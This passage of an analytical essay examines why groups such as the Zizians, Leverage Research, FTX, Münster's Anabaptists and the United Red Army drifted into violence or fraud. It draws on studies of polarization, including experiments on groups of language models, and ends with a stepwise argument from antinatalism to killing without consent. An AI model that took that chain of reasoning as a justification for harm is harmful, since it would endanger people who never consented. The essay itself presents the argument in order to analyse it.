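Yudkowsky gave a harmless example of the original idea in 2025. Snyder had dictated a 1,500-word letter addressed to him over the phone from jail, describing himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that "audience should not be a reward for crime". His refusal denied Snyder what he wanted and gave others less reason to try the same thing, while Yudkowsky gave up almost nothing.

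However, the Zizians could reply that the figures are wrong. If the harm of giving in is 90 instead of 1, fighting has to prevent only about 10% of the threats. So a person who thinks arrest is nearly as bad as death needs very little deterrence to justify a fight. LaSota seems to see her situation roughly this way. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ ringleader accuses Trump admin of transgender ‘genocide’ in courtroom tirade*, citing The Banner, quotes her telling a judge that the government's intentions towards transgender people were "very clear: genocide". Prison can be dangerous for a trans woman, and according to Moise, LaSota's lawyer says she has been assaulted twice in custody. But if this belief makes fighting look reasonable, the argument depends mainly on a factual claim about the state, and decision theory adds little to it. The reply also doesn't justify stabbing a landlord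 over rent.

### Did the beliefs cause the violence?

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the group's beliefs as excuses and attribute the real control to threats, isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed with this view of their own groups. Brennan is unusually confident for someone who also describes the account as speculative, writing that the evidence is "unequivocal" that the Zizians attacked their landlord and fought the police because of their decision theory. But Brennan also says that the Zizians had no former members to interview and had cut themselves off from their old friends.

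Brennan's best evidence is that the Zizians argued for their version of the theory, seriously and coherently, for years before anyone was hurt. This makes it harder to suspect them of making excuses than it is with Bernhard Rothmann, who published his defence of polygamy after the practice had begun. Still, a belief can come before an act without causing it, and nobody knows how many people read LaSota's blog, agreed with it and never hurt anyone.

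Snyder is Brennan's other main piece of evidence. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled him by keeping him awake or cutting him off from his friends. If he killed Lind, ideas he had read online may have been enough to lead him to do it. If so, removing a leader doesn't necessarily make her ideas harmless.

But Snyder appears to have applied for a marriage licence with Youngblut, so he knew at least one person in the circle well. Criminals with no interest in decision theory also kill witnesses to win a particular case, which is the motive prosecutors allege. A Zizian might describe the prosecution as a threat and the killing as escalation, but loyalty to the defendants would explain the killing just as well.

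Other events fit Brennan's explanation to different degrees. The attack on Lind in 2022 followed a long quarrel over rent with people who had little money and nowhere else to park their trucks. Poverty and the risk of eviction explain the dispute, but very few tenants in that position attack their landlord with a sword, so something else must have made it seem acceptable. The killing of the Zajkos fits badly because nobody has reported a threat from them that their killer might have been responding to. Whether their daughter was involved is for a court to decide.

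The Vermont shootout fits the decision theory explanation best, at least as the prosecution describes it. A traffic stop over a visa is the sort of minor threat that most people give in to without thinking. One of Brennan's interviewees, who was familiar with the Zizians, suggested more simply that when the fate of every sentient being seems to depend on what you do, even an argument over who washed the dishes seems enormous, so a gunfight with the police no longer stands out. The two armed people might also just have been afraid of arrest.

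Isolation probably made all of this more likely. Friends lost touch with Bauckholt in the autumn of 2023 and with Youngblut in May 2024, months before the shooting. Several people told Brennan that the main sign someone had become a Zizian was disappearing from the internet for a few months and then appearing in the news, wanted for murder. Someone isolated with a few people who share a theory will rarely hear the objection about courts and police, which most outsiders could easily raise. Brennan thinks the sleep practices impaired members' reasoning. This is plausible, but there is no record of how much anyone had slept before the killings.

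Hostility to transgender people contributed to the group's isolation. Brennan notes that families often cut off their transgender relatives, who may then struggle to make friends and find it hard to leave a small group that accepts them. If the protesters' lawsuit accurately described their treatment in 2019, they also had a real grievance against the police. None of this makes people violent, since many transgender people live with the same hostility and hurt nobody. But it may explain why the group's members had so few other people to turn to and were ready to believe the worst about the state.

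The beliefs therefore seem to explain how the conflicts ended better than how they began. Disputes over rent and encounters with the police are common, and nearly all of them end without anyone dying. A rule against ever backing down removes the usual way of ending them peacefully. Brennan, who thinks rationalists should keep acting on their ideas, suggests that they talk more about "ethical injunctions", meaning things, such as murder, that you shouldn't do even if you have a really good argument for them.

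One person, the protester who pleaded no contest in 2026, left the group. They told Rolling Stone that they had broken off contact in 2022, before the attack on Lind. Nobody has linked them to any of the later killings.

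## What drives the drift

A preacher in Münster, a Japanese revolutionary and a cryptocurrency trader shared almost no premises, so no single doctrine explains why groups drift. Psychologists and people who knew some of these groups have proposed causes that could work whatever a group believes. Talking to like-minded people may make members' views more extreme, and members may mistake repetition for confirmation. Moderates may leave, and those who stay may compete to look devoted. A group may also learn to distrust the reactions that would normally stop it. Each cause has some evidence to support it, but also cases it doesn't fit.

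### Discussion

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion than before. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French students for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students rated their opinions alone, discussed them until they agreed, and then rated them alone again. They began mildly in favour of de Gaulle and mildly against Americans, and after the discussion they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less.

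*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) calls the pattern a "striking empirical regularity" and predicts, for instance, that opponents of the minimum wage will oppose it more after talking to each other. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a test of the idea in Colorado, with sixty-three people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

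Psychologists usually give two explanations, which can both be true. The first is about the arguments people hear. Suppose six people lean towards sharing all their property, and each can think of four arguments for it and one against. When they talk, everyone hears many new arguments in favour and few against, so even a fair-minded member will probably end up more convinced. The second is about status. People like to be at least as committed to a shared ideal as their friends are, so some will take a stronger position when they discover that their friends are more committed.

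Leverage Research in 2018 seems to fit this pattern. Staff who already suspected something was spreading between them met to compare symptoms, and their fear grew. But nobody measured their opinions before and after those meetings.

Polarization explains the preachers of Münster less well. When Jan van Leiden proposed polygamy, Bernhard Rothmann and others at first objected. If discussion had only strengthened their initial view, they would have ended up more firmly opposed. Likewise, most leading Quakers around Philadelphia accepted slavery in the 1730s, but the Quakers later forbade it. Polarization can make a group's existing view more extreme, but something else has to explain why a group reverses its view.

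Discussion also doesn't always polarize people. The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts, without having to agree on a verdict. Participants often change their minds, but they don't consistently become more extreme. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered 523 American voters near Dallas for a long weekend, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals.

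Those groups were mixed, which might be the whole explanation. The Finnish researchers Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested this by having people with similar views on immigration discuss it with a moderator and rules. Opponents of immigration became somewhat more favourable to it. So talking with like-minded people isn't enough to make people more extreme, and how they conduct the discussion also matters.

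### Sacrificial dilemmas

Other experiments have tested whether groups lean in a particular moral direction. Most use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. Psychologists call approving of the harm a "utilitarian" judgment.

In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, Keshmirian (2021) had seventy-three Germans read sixteen stories. Half were sacrificial dilemmas from earlier research, and the rest were closer to ordinary life. In one of these, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany but keeps quiet so that a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs can go through. Participants first rated privately, from 1 to 7, how acceptable each decision was. Then, in sixteen groups of four or five, they had three minutes to discuss each of eight stories and agree on a rating. Finally, they rated all sixteen stories in private again.

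*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, *Cognition*, 2022) found that groups' ratings were more utilitarian than the private ratings their members gave before and after the discussion.

Keshmirian concluded that being in a group relieves the stress of approving a forbidden act. In a second experiment, held online, members were less anxious during and after the discussion. She doubted that members wanted to look virtuous, because people tend to trust those who refuse to do harm, and the groups were not less utilitarian. She also doubted that discussion had persuaded them, because they did not keep their new opinions in private.

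The evidence for the stress explanation is fairly weak. She had not registered it as a hypothesis before the study. If feeling calmer makes people more utilitarian, it's odd that participants' private ratings did not also shift, since they were still calmer after the discussion.

The gap between public and private judgment may matter more for drift than the direction of the shift. A group can announce a verdict its members don't hold, and each member may then assume the others meant it. This plausibly happened in the United Red Army's huts. Members who were reluctant to beat their comrades saw everyone else take part, and the two leaders who objected did so only within the central committee.

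Later results conflict. In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues gave ten dilemmas to 221 people, first alone and then in small groups. Keshmirian cites the study as further evidence that groups are more utilitarian. A preprint, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to separate the possible reasons for such a difference. It found that groups gave more weight than individuals to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, but cared just as much about moral rules, such as the rule against killing.

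Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that found evidence against a utilitarian shift. Participants rated how acceptable and how morally required each of the two options in a dilemma was. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required, a compromise that nearly everyone could accept. The groups also moved towards the view most members had started with, and this time members changed their private opinions too.

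Kahane (2015) argues in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that when ordinary people approve of sacrificing one person to save five in these dilemmas, their answers lack essential features of the utilitarian outlook. On his account, common-sense moral ideas explain the answers better. So even if groups approve more sacrifices, this wouldn't show that discussion turns people into consequentialists.

The group didn't turn Sam Bankman-Fried into a utilitarian, since he was one before he founded Alameda. A shift within the group might help explain his colleagues' behavior. Caroline Ellison testified that hearing his views made her more willing to lie and steal over time, which sounds like the lasting private change that Germar found and Keshmirian did not.

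### Groups of language models

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These experiments can help isolate the effect of discussion because the models have no friendships or jobs to lose.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models. Each model first rated moral dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of it exchanged arguments for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment. All six models rated direct harm, such as pushing a man to his death to save five others, as more acceptable in groups than alone, though for GPT-4.1 the effect was clear only in groups of three. The ratings didn't change significantly when the harm was indirect, for instance when someone flips a switch.

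Copies of one model have no differing experiences to share, so exchanging arguments is apparently enough to change a verdict, even without new facts. But the resemblance to people may be superficial. Human groups seem to give more weight to consequences, whereas the groups of models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. The models are also a poor independent check on human behaviour because they were trained on human writing.

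Liu and colleagues modelled one of their simulations on the 1969 experiment but did not find the polarization that experiment would predict. They gave four simulated participants opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, for an average of 1.5. Polarization should have raised the average, but over twenty-four versions of the simulation it fell by 0.09, practically no change. Most participants ended up between 1 and 2.

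Liu and colleagues then added instructions that might produce polarization. When they told participants to say what they really thought instead of settling in the middle, the discussions became two and a half times as long, but opinions stayed where they were. This may be peculiar to the models, which developers generally train to be agreeable. Still, it's a reason not to assume that longer discussions make groups more extreme.

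A few participants who never change their minds can have a much larger effect. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five such extremists in a simulated population of 104 and had everyone discuss an election. The population's average opinion moved towards the extremists by nearly three points on a seven-point scale with three of the four models, but by only 0.9 points with the fourth. The extremists couldn't have moved the average by more than about 0.3 points on their own, so the others must have followed them. A group around an immovable leader, such as Mori Tsuneo's, is more like this simulation than an open discussion, but the models differed so much that it's hard to guess how people would behave.

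### False agreement

Agreement is good evidence only if people reached it separately. Suppose a group starts out undecided about a claim and then reads an argument that makes it three times as likely to be true as false. The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%. All five members have read the same argument and say that they are convinced. If each of them counts these five opinions as independent evidence, they multiply the odds five times:

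3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

They now think the odds that the claim is true are 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. The odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%, because there was only one argument. Someone might reasonably refuse to risk a friend's safety at 75% but accept the risk at 99.6%.

Being a little sceptical doesn't help much. If a member counts her own opinion at 3 to 1 and the other four members' opinions at only 2 to 1 each, she still arrives at 48 to 1.

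In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein call people who make this kind of mistake "Credulous Bayesians". A Bayesian adjusts her confidence according to the strength of the evidence. Credulous Bayesians sensibly learn from what others say, but don't allow enough for the circumstances in which others say it.

Sometimes a leader arranges false agreement. When Brent Dill sent an objector the one follower who took Dill's side, the objector had no way to know that three others had disagreed. False agreement can also happen by accident. Brennan observes that you can get someone to believe nonsense by introducing them to four people who already believe it and keeping them away from critics. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and often slept with people who had learned the same techniques from the same teachers. Two colleagues said they had found the warehouse that Geoff Anders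 was picturing just after hearing him describe it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described well how agreement can come from tone of voice. In "My Early Beliefs", a memoir he read to friends in 1938, he recalled the circle of young men at Cambridge who took up G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* when it came out in 1903. (Philosophers name the common-sense reply to shocking arguments after the same Moore.) The circle believed that nothing mattered except states of mind, especially those involved in love, beauty and the pursuit of truth. They debated questions such as whether, if A loves B and wrongly believes that B loves him, it would be better or worse for A to find out.

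Their theory was that people simply perceive which states of mind are good, so it offered no way to settle such questions. They supposed that some people might have better moral judgment, as some are better judges of port. In practice, according to Keynes, whoever could best use "the accents of infallibility" won the argument. Moore would greet a remark with a gasp of disbelief, as if either he or the speaker must be mad. Lytton Strachey, the future biographer, preferred a grim silence.

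Keynes wrote more than thirty years after the events, for an audience that enjoyed being teased, and Leonard Woolf, another member of the circle, later said the memoir distorted their beliefs. But Keynes's description is plausible. The circle's members were some of the cleverest young people in England, and they rejected conventional morality, as several of the dangerous groups did. They did little harm because their conclusions were mostly about which friendships and works of art to value.

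False agreement makes a group too sure of whatever opinion it holds, even a sensible one, so it can't explain drift by itself. Some other cause has to introduce the bad idea, and false agreement then removes the doubt that might have kept people from acting on it.

### Selective exit

A group can become more extreme without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a group has ten members, one at each score from 1 (most moderate) to 10 (most extreme). Their average is 5.5. If the three most moderate members leave, the average rises to 7.

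Departures can also cause more departures. Suppose a member leaves when the group's average is more than three points above her own score. At first, only members 1 and 2 are that far below the average. When they leave, the average rises to 6.5, and member 3, who was within three points of the original average, leaves too. The average rises to 7 and the departures stop. If members tolerate a gap of only two points, departures continue until only the five most extreme members remain, with an average of 8.

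When the most moderate members leave a group, those who remain become more extreme. Rationalists call this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid gets colder as its fastest molecules escape.

Alameda Research may be an example of drift caused by critics leaving. The people who left in 2018 included those who had tried to remove Bankman-Fried, so the firm lost critics whether or not he persuaded anyone. In Münster, the Anabaptists instead expelled everyone who refused baptism. Expulsion also removes dissenters, and it shows those who remain what happens to people who dissent.

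Exit can also improve a group's views. When slaveholders left the Quakers, the remaining members were on average more opposed to slavery, and they were right to oppose it. But exit can't explain where new ideas come from, because it only changes the proportions of opinions already present.

Selection also doesn't explain the worst of the purge in Japan. It probably mattered earlier, when the less committed students stayed out of the mountains. But the group was holding its members by force as it became more violent, and nobody escaped until February, by which time most of the twelve victims were dead.

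### Competition in devotion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed in 2023 that groups such as FTX, Leverage and the Zizians went wrong mainly because people want to fit in. His hypothesis combines selective exit with a contest for respect and goes roughly like this:

1. An ordinary group forms around a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing as much good as possible.
2. Members win respect by showing that they live up to it.
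3. If they are insecure, or are competing for something scarce, they try to show more devotion than the others.
4. People who dislike the contest leave, which raises the standard for everyone else.
5. The remaining members have to do, or profess, still more extreme things to stand out.

Habryka thinks that, in the wrong surroundings, the wish to fit in could push around nine in ten people into extreme beliefs or seriously immoral acts. On his account, most people behave normally because that wish usually pushes them towards being boring. He also suggests that groups which drive their members to extremes tend to destroy themselves, so most religions and institutions that last don't drive their members to extremes.

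The contest can continue even if nobody believes in the standard. Members have to guess what the others will admire, so they do things that look devoted even when those things do little to advance the group's goal. In the Japanese huts, Toyama Mieko was in danger, and hitting a corpse was a way for her to show willingness to the people judging her, though it could not make her or anybody else a better communist.

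One of Brennan's interviewees remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last potato chip signalled that someone intended to let down their comrades. One would expect this if people were competing over their moral character and had no agreed way to measure it. Another interviewee, who was familiar with the Zizians, said that believing every action has great meaning is empowering but can also make people obsessed with whether they are bad.

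Habryka called this explanation his leading guess, but gave it no more than a 50% chance of explaining these cases and said he might be confused about the whole subject. The weakest part is his description of FTX as repeatedly purging people who weren't committed enough. Ordinary fraudsters also use customers' money to hide their losses, without competing to prove their devotion.

A demanding standard can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He told Brennan that he used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on whether he learned to program. He did learn, became less depressed, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity. He had the grand cause and the insecurity that Habryka's hypothesis requires, but his housemates rewarded him for getting a job.

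### Explaining away the alarm

Most people who talk themselves into a terrible plan will at some point feel that it's terrible. Groups can lose this warning if their members learn to attribute the feeling to something else.

People who explain away their revulsion at an act lose a reason not to do it. Suppose people recoil from nine out of ten wrong acts and one out of ten acceptable ones. Someone who was undecided about an act and finds that she recoils from it should then think the odds are 9 to 1 that it's wrong. Suppose her friends then convince her that she recoils only because of her upbringing, and would do so whether or not the act was wrong. Her revulsion is then no longer evidence, even if it feels as strong as before, and the odds return to even.

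| Group | Ordinary reaction | What members took it for |
|---|---|---|
| Münster | Rothmann's objection to polygamy | A mistake about scripture |
| Oneida | Special love for one partner or one's own child | Selfishness |
| United Red Army | Unease about beating a comrade | Weakness |
| Black Lotus | Trust in other people's good intentions | Failure to see their hidden motives |
| FTX, by Ellison's account | Reluctance to lie or steal | Obedience to rules with no sound justification |
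| Zizians | Reluctance to break social rules | Social conditioning |
| Quaker reformers | Woolman's unease about selling a woman | Evidence that slavery was wrong |

According to Brennan, Dill taught Black Lotus members that men act mostly to get sex, and women mostly to get resources for their children. When somebody outside the group was popular or respected, he would point out, or invent, ways that person exploited the weak. A follower who accepted this could dismiss any outsider's criticism, however kind it seemed. The theory was also hard to refute, because someone who sincerely denied having a selfish motive might be deceiving himself.

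Leverage is a mixed case. Its staff had no general theory that moral reactions were worthless, and some acted on their alarm, as Tee Barnett did when he refused to give up his friend. But when Emily Crotteau warned that bodywork was hurting people, Anders suspected her of wanting to monopolise it. That suspicion gave him a reason to discount her warning without deciding whether it was true.

Explaining away moral unease doesn't always cause the drift. The Zizians had their theory of social conditioning years before anyone died, so it could have influenced what they did. Mori told members that their unease was weakness only after the beatings had begun, when he and they badly needed an excuse. Mori's doctrine could prolong the violence but did not start it.

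Some reactions also deserve to be dismissed as products of upbringing. Many white Americans, for example, once recoiled from the idea of living as equals with freed slaves because they had been raised to. A group that never questioned its reactions would keep all of its society's prejudices. Groups usually go wrong by questioning only the inconvenient reactions. Mori had a theory to explain other people's unease, but he never seems to have asked what explained his own confidence.

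### Beliefs or coercion

Some academics think that coercion controls the members of abusive groups and that beliefs only excuse it, so they would put little weight on doctrines such as Mori's. Brennan's interviewees mostly rejected that view of their own groups. They agreed that isolation had made matters worse but thought the beliefs were the main reason things went wrong.

Brennan traces the danger to two things that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even by unusual means or by breaking rules. Countless people have already tested conventional ways of living, but someone who lives by a new theory of psychology or decision-making is testing it on herself and the people around her.

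The danger grows if she hasn't checked the theory. Jessica Taylor told Brennan that some rationalists who distrust experts "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." They then have neither society's usual ways of catching errors nor their own judgment.

The historical cases offer some support to both sides. If coercion is the main cause, harm should stop when the coercion does, and the Japanese group did stop choosing victims once Mori and Nagata Hiroko had left. Steinhoff's explanation, which relies on ordinary social processes, also gives ideology a fairly small role. But coercion can't explain the form the harm took. Although exhausted and frightened people may believe almost anything, it took a particular doctrine to persuade Leverage's staff that a colleague was infecting them with mental objects, or the Japanese students that a beating was a form of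 help.

The witnesses on both sides have reasons to favor their own explanation. Brennan's interviewees mostly come from a community that is proud of acting on ideas, and they may rather believe that a theory misled them than that they gave in to social pressure. People also often don't notice when they are under such pressure. Survivors of the Japanese purge had the opposite incentive, because blaming the situation made them seem less guilty.

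The two accounts are compatible if they answer different questions. A group's beliefs largely determine whom it harms and for what purpose, while pressure and isolation largely determine whether a doubting member can speak up or leave. In Münster, for example, Rothmann's reading of the Old Testament permitted polygamy, but the regime imprisoned women because it had the power to do so.

### Vulnerable recruits

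Another explanation is that these groups attract people who are already in trouble. Brennan reports that some members of harmful rationalist groups were rich and stable, but most were in precarious positions. Many were mentally ill, traumatized or unemployed, or could barely afford a place to sleep. Yudkowsky's essays appealed to them partly by implying that learning to think clearly could solve their problems and give them a role in saving the world. Those who believed AI might soon kill everyone, but lacked the skills to work on the problem, were liable to join any project that promised to let them help.

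Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences in the same organisation. She thinks a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to object or leave.

Members' vulnerability seems to explain who gets hurt better than it explains why groups drift. Blume was as vulnerable as many people who came to harm, and his group helped him. Bankman-Fried's colleagues could have found well-paid work elsewhere. The Red Army Faction recruited at good universities, and a prosperous cloth merchant became mayor of Anabaptist Münster. Having vulnerable members may make it easier for a group to keep doing harm, because fewer of them are able to leave.

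Brennan's interviewees also disagree about whether the wider community should have done more. One thought the early rationalists stopped helping struggling newcomers once they were doing well themselves. Brennan isn't sure, and thinks the community supports many such people and also fails many.

### More harmful, or only more interesting

One interviewee suggested that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse at work, rape and murder happen in all sorts of communities. A landlord's death in a quarrel over rent may get only a short report in the local paper, but journalists will write about it for years if his alleged attackers have an unusual theory of decision-making.

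Nobody has the figures to rule this out. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs and says some seem to have done no harm beyond having bad opinions. To tell whether that is a lot, researchers would need to know how many groups the community has produced altogether, and how often people come to harm in similar groups of young adults who live and work together, such as start-ups, theatre companies and churches.

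If the rates were the same, the causes described here might still explain how particular groups changed, but there would be no excess of such groups to explain. The count would also have to include groups like Benton House, which outsiders have had little reason to hear about. When Brennan asked about daily life in groups of this kind, one interviewee mentioned starting a novel, helping someone immigrate and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

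## What separates the harmful cases from the others

The seven groups differed in how much harm they did and who suffered it. The table lists six features that might explain why.

| Group | Decisive premise | Leader's power | Contact with outsiders | Ease of leaving | Outside test of success | Who bore the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | Ancient Israel is a pattern to copy | Nearly total by late 1534 | Cut off by the siege | Very hard | Prophecies, explained away when they failed | Expelled citizens, women, dissenters | Executions, forced marriage, conquest |
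| Quakers | Treat others as you would be treated, whatever their colour | Spread among many meetings | Constant | Easy for members | None for the moral question | Slaveholding members; enslaved people during the delay | Members had to free their slaves |
| Oneida | Exclusive love is selfish | Great | Regular, through trade | Possible, but hard for the young | Business profits | Members, above all the young | Sexual abuse, then a peaceful end |
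| United Red Army | Beating a comrade can help him become a communist | Great | Almost none | Forbidden | None | Mostly members | Twelve members dead |
| Leverage Research | Harmful mental objects pass between colleagues | Considerable | Limited by secrecy | Possible, but costly | None for the psychology | Staff | Lasting distress for some |
| FTX | A donor should be neutral to risk | Great | Constant | Easy for staff | Profits, but the accounts were false | Customers, investors, lenders | Billions lost, fraud conviction |
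| Zizians | Always escalate when threatened (Brennan's reading) | Disputed | Little | Few had anywhere else to go | None | Outsiders and two members | Six linked deaths, no verdicts on the killings |

No single feature cleanly separates the harmful groups from the others. John Humphrey Noyes had about as much authority at Oneida as Mori Tsuneo had in the mountains, but Noyes's followers gave up group marriage peacefully when he told them to. FTX dealt with outsiders every day and still cost them billions of dollars. Members of all three groups linked to killings rarely heard from people who disagreed with them and had few safe ways to leave. But all three groups were also in conflict with an army or the police, which may have caused both the isolation and the violence.

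Seven chosen cases can suggest causes but can't establish them. Three of the groups were linked to killings and four were not. If a yes-or-no feature were assigned to each group by coin toss, it would separate the three from the four exactly 1 time in 64. With fifty unrelated features, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is better than even. Anyone comparing the groups also knows how each story ended, and may well judge a leader more powerful because people died.

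### Outside tests

Brennan thinks rationalist groups do well to the extent that they deal with the world outside the group. Members of Benton House learned to drive, got programming jobs and played calibration games, which test whether people are right as often as they expect to be. Like members of some harmful groups, they believed the future of the universe was at stake, but they spent their days on tasks where failure would be visible.

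CFAR developed techniques for changing how people think, as Leverage did, which makes it look like an exception. But it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept only those after which participants seemed happier and better off. This is a poor test of whether a technique works, since people often enjoy a workshop whatever it teaches. Still, CFAR would probably have noticed if a technique gave strangers panic attacks. At Leverage, the people who tried bodywork were colleagues whose work depended on it.

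CFAR is an imperfect comparison. Brennan says it sometimes blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy, and Jessica Taylor thought that much of what people condemned at Leverage also happened around CFAR. Still, the contrast gives some reason to think that inward-looking work is risky in itself. Brennan observes that five hours of emotional discussion can make any conflict, however small, seem profoundly important and impossible to solve.

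Passing an outside test is evidence only about what the test measures. Customers who used Oneida's animal traps could tell whether the traps worked, but not how the community treated girls. FTX's growth impressed investors while customers' money was missing. In Münster, the defenders repelled an assault in August 1534, and Jan van Leiden became king soon afterwards, as though the military success had confirmed his religious claims.

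The Quakers, on the other hand, could not have run an experiment to find out whether slavery was wrong. Tests help most when a moral conclusion depends on a factual claim. Mori's conclusion did, because he justified beatings by claiming that they made people better revolutionaries, and every victim's death was evidence against that claim. A group that tests its factual claims can still have terrible aims, but it will find out sooner when hurting people does not serve those aims.

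### Ease of leaving

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, discussing high-demand groups, told Brennan that nothing substitutes for a good BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Negotiators use the term for what a person can fall back on if talks fail. A member with savings and friends elsewhere can object to a practice and leave if nobody listens, but someone whose job, home and therapist all depend on the group may have to go along with it.

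Brennan advises people to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to have friends outside their main circle. Outsiders can also make leaving easier or harder. Leverage's staff found they had to defend or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer. Brennan suggests that friends of someone in a troubled group talk to them about ordinary things and not make them justify the group.

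Being able to leave a group protects its members much better than it protects anyone else. Alameda's dissenters left in 2018 and suffered little from what followed, but their departure didn't protect FTX's future customers and may have left them worse off. Quaker slaveholders could join another church, but their slaves stayed enslaved. The freedom to leave therefore matters most when a group's own members are the likely victims, as they were in Japan.

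### Who pays

Some radical conclusions require members to give something up. Menno Simons's followers stopped fighting back, and the Quakers of 1776 had to free their slaves. Other conclusions allow members to harm people who never consented, such as the citizens of Münster who refused baptism or the customers of FTX.

Of the three candidates, whether a doctrine permits harming people seems the most closely connected with harm to outsiders. This is partly true by definition, but the test is still useful because observers can examine what a doctrine permits before anyone acts on it.

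Harmful cases are harder to identify when members appear to have agreed to what happened. Brent Dill's followers chose to spend their time and money on him, and the women of Oneida signed pledges to let Noyes decide whether they would be mothers. How far these agreements show real consent depends on what would have happened to someone who refused, so an observer needs to consider consent together with how easily members could leave.

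Deciding what counts as a harm also takes moral judgment. A slaveholder who had to free his slaves lost something valuable, and he might have complained that other Friends were making him pay for their opinions. But he had no right to own those people. Anyone who merely counted the people who lost something against their will would miss this, and might also overlook the harm that slavery had already done to the slaves.

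### A bombing without a commune

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. In a recording quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), he called himself "anti-life" and said IVF was "kind of the epitome of pro-life ideology".

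Bartkus got his ideas from online forums and videos. He did not live in a commune, and no leader controlled his food or sleep. *Murder of the Universe?* (Pozzoli, 2025) describes a half-hour recording in which he raises objections on behalf of imaginary listeners and rejects them, with no real opponent there to reply.

Prosecutors alleged that he had help from Daniel Park, a man from Washington state who shared his views. Park sent him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, they said, then stayed at his house for two weeks and ran experiments with him in the garage. OPB reports that Park seemed to have posted in an antinatalist forum for nearly a decade. The allegations never went to trial because Park died in custody within weeks of his arrest, according to KABC's *Alleged co-conspirator in Palm Springs fertility clinic explosion dies in federal custody* (2025).

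People with related beliefs can behave very differently. Harper's (2024) followed Alex and Dietz, two activists against having children, on a road trip from Texas to Ontario. They kept going after a truck hit their van and Dietz's gout flared up, and spent their days holding signs in the heat among strangers who could answer back. Arguing in public might have kept them peaceful, or peaceful people might be more willing to do it.

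The bombing shows that a person can act on an extreme moral theory without living among people who share it. Isolation may still matter, because someone can be online all day and rarely hear a serious objection. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a commentator who thought a combination of isolation, psychological distress and online radicalisation was a more likely cause than philosophy alone. Leaving would also have been physically easy for Bartkus, since he only had to stop reading. His clearest similarity to the harmful groups was a doctrine that he thought allowed him to hurt people without their consent.

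### From not creating life to ending it

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. Its best-known defender is the South African philosopher David Benatar, who set out his asymmetry argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

| | Pain | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| The person exists | Present, which is bad | Present, which is good |
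| The person never exists | Absent, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

According to the encyclopedia entry *David Benatar*, Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody benefits from it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On this view, never existing has the advantage of avoiding pain and no disadvantage, since nobody is deprived of pleasure, so coming into existence is always a harm, however pleasant the life.

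The asymmetry fits some common judgments. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but few think a couple wrongs anyone by not having a happy child. A critic can explain both judgments more simply: the suffering child would exist and have a complaint, while a child who is never born has none. On this explanation, the absence of pain in an empty world is not bad, but not good either, so a life with enough pleasure can be better than no life.

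Benatar also argues that human lives are much worse than people think. In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) lists some of Benatar's evidence, from everyday hunger, itches and frustration to grief and disease. Benatar says chronic pain is common but that "there is no such thing as chronic pleasure". He thinks people overlook this because they are biased towards optimism, get used to bad conditions and compare themselves with others who are equally badly off.

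Getting from antinatalism to violence takes several more steps:

1. It is better never to come into existence.
2. So it is better for people who already exist to die.
3. The same is true of every creature that can suffer.
4. So it is right to bring those deaths about, even without consent.

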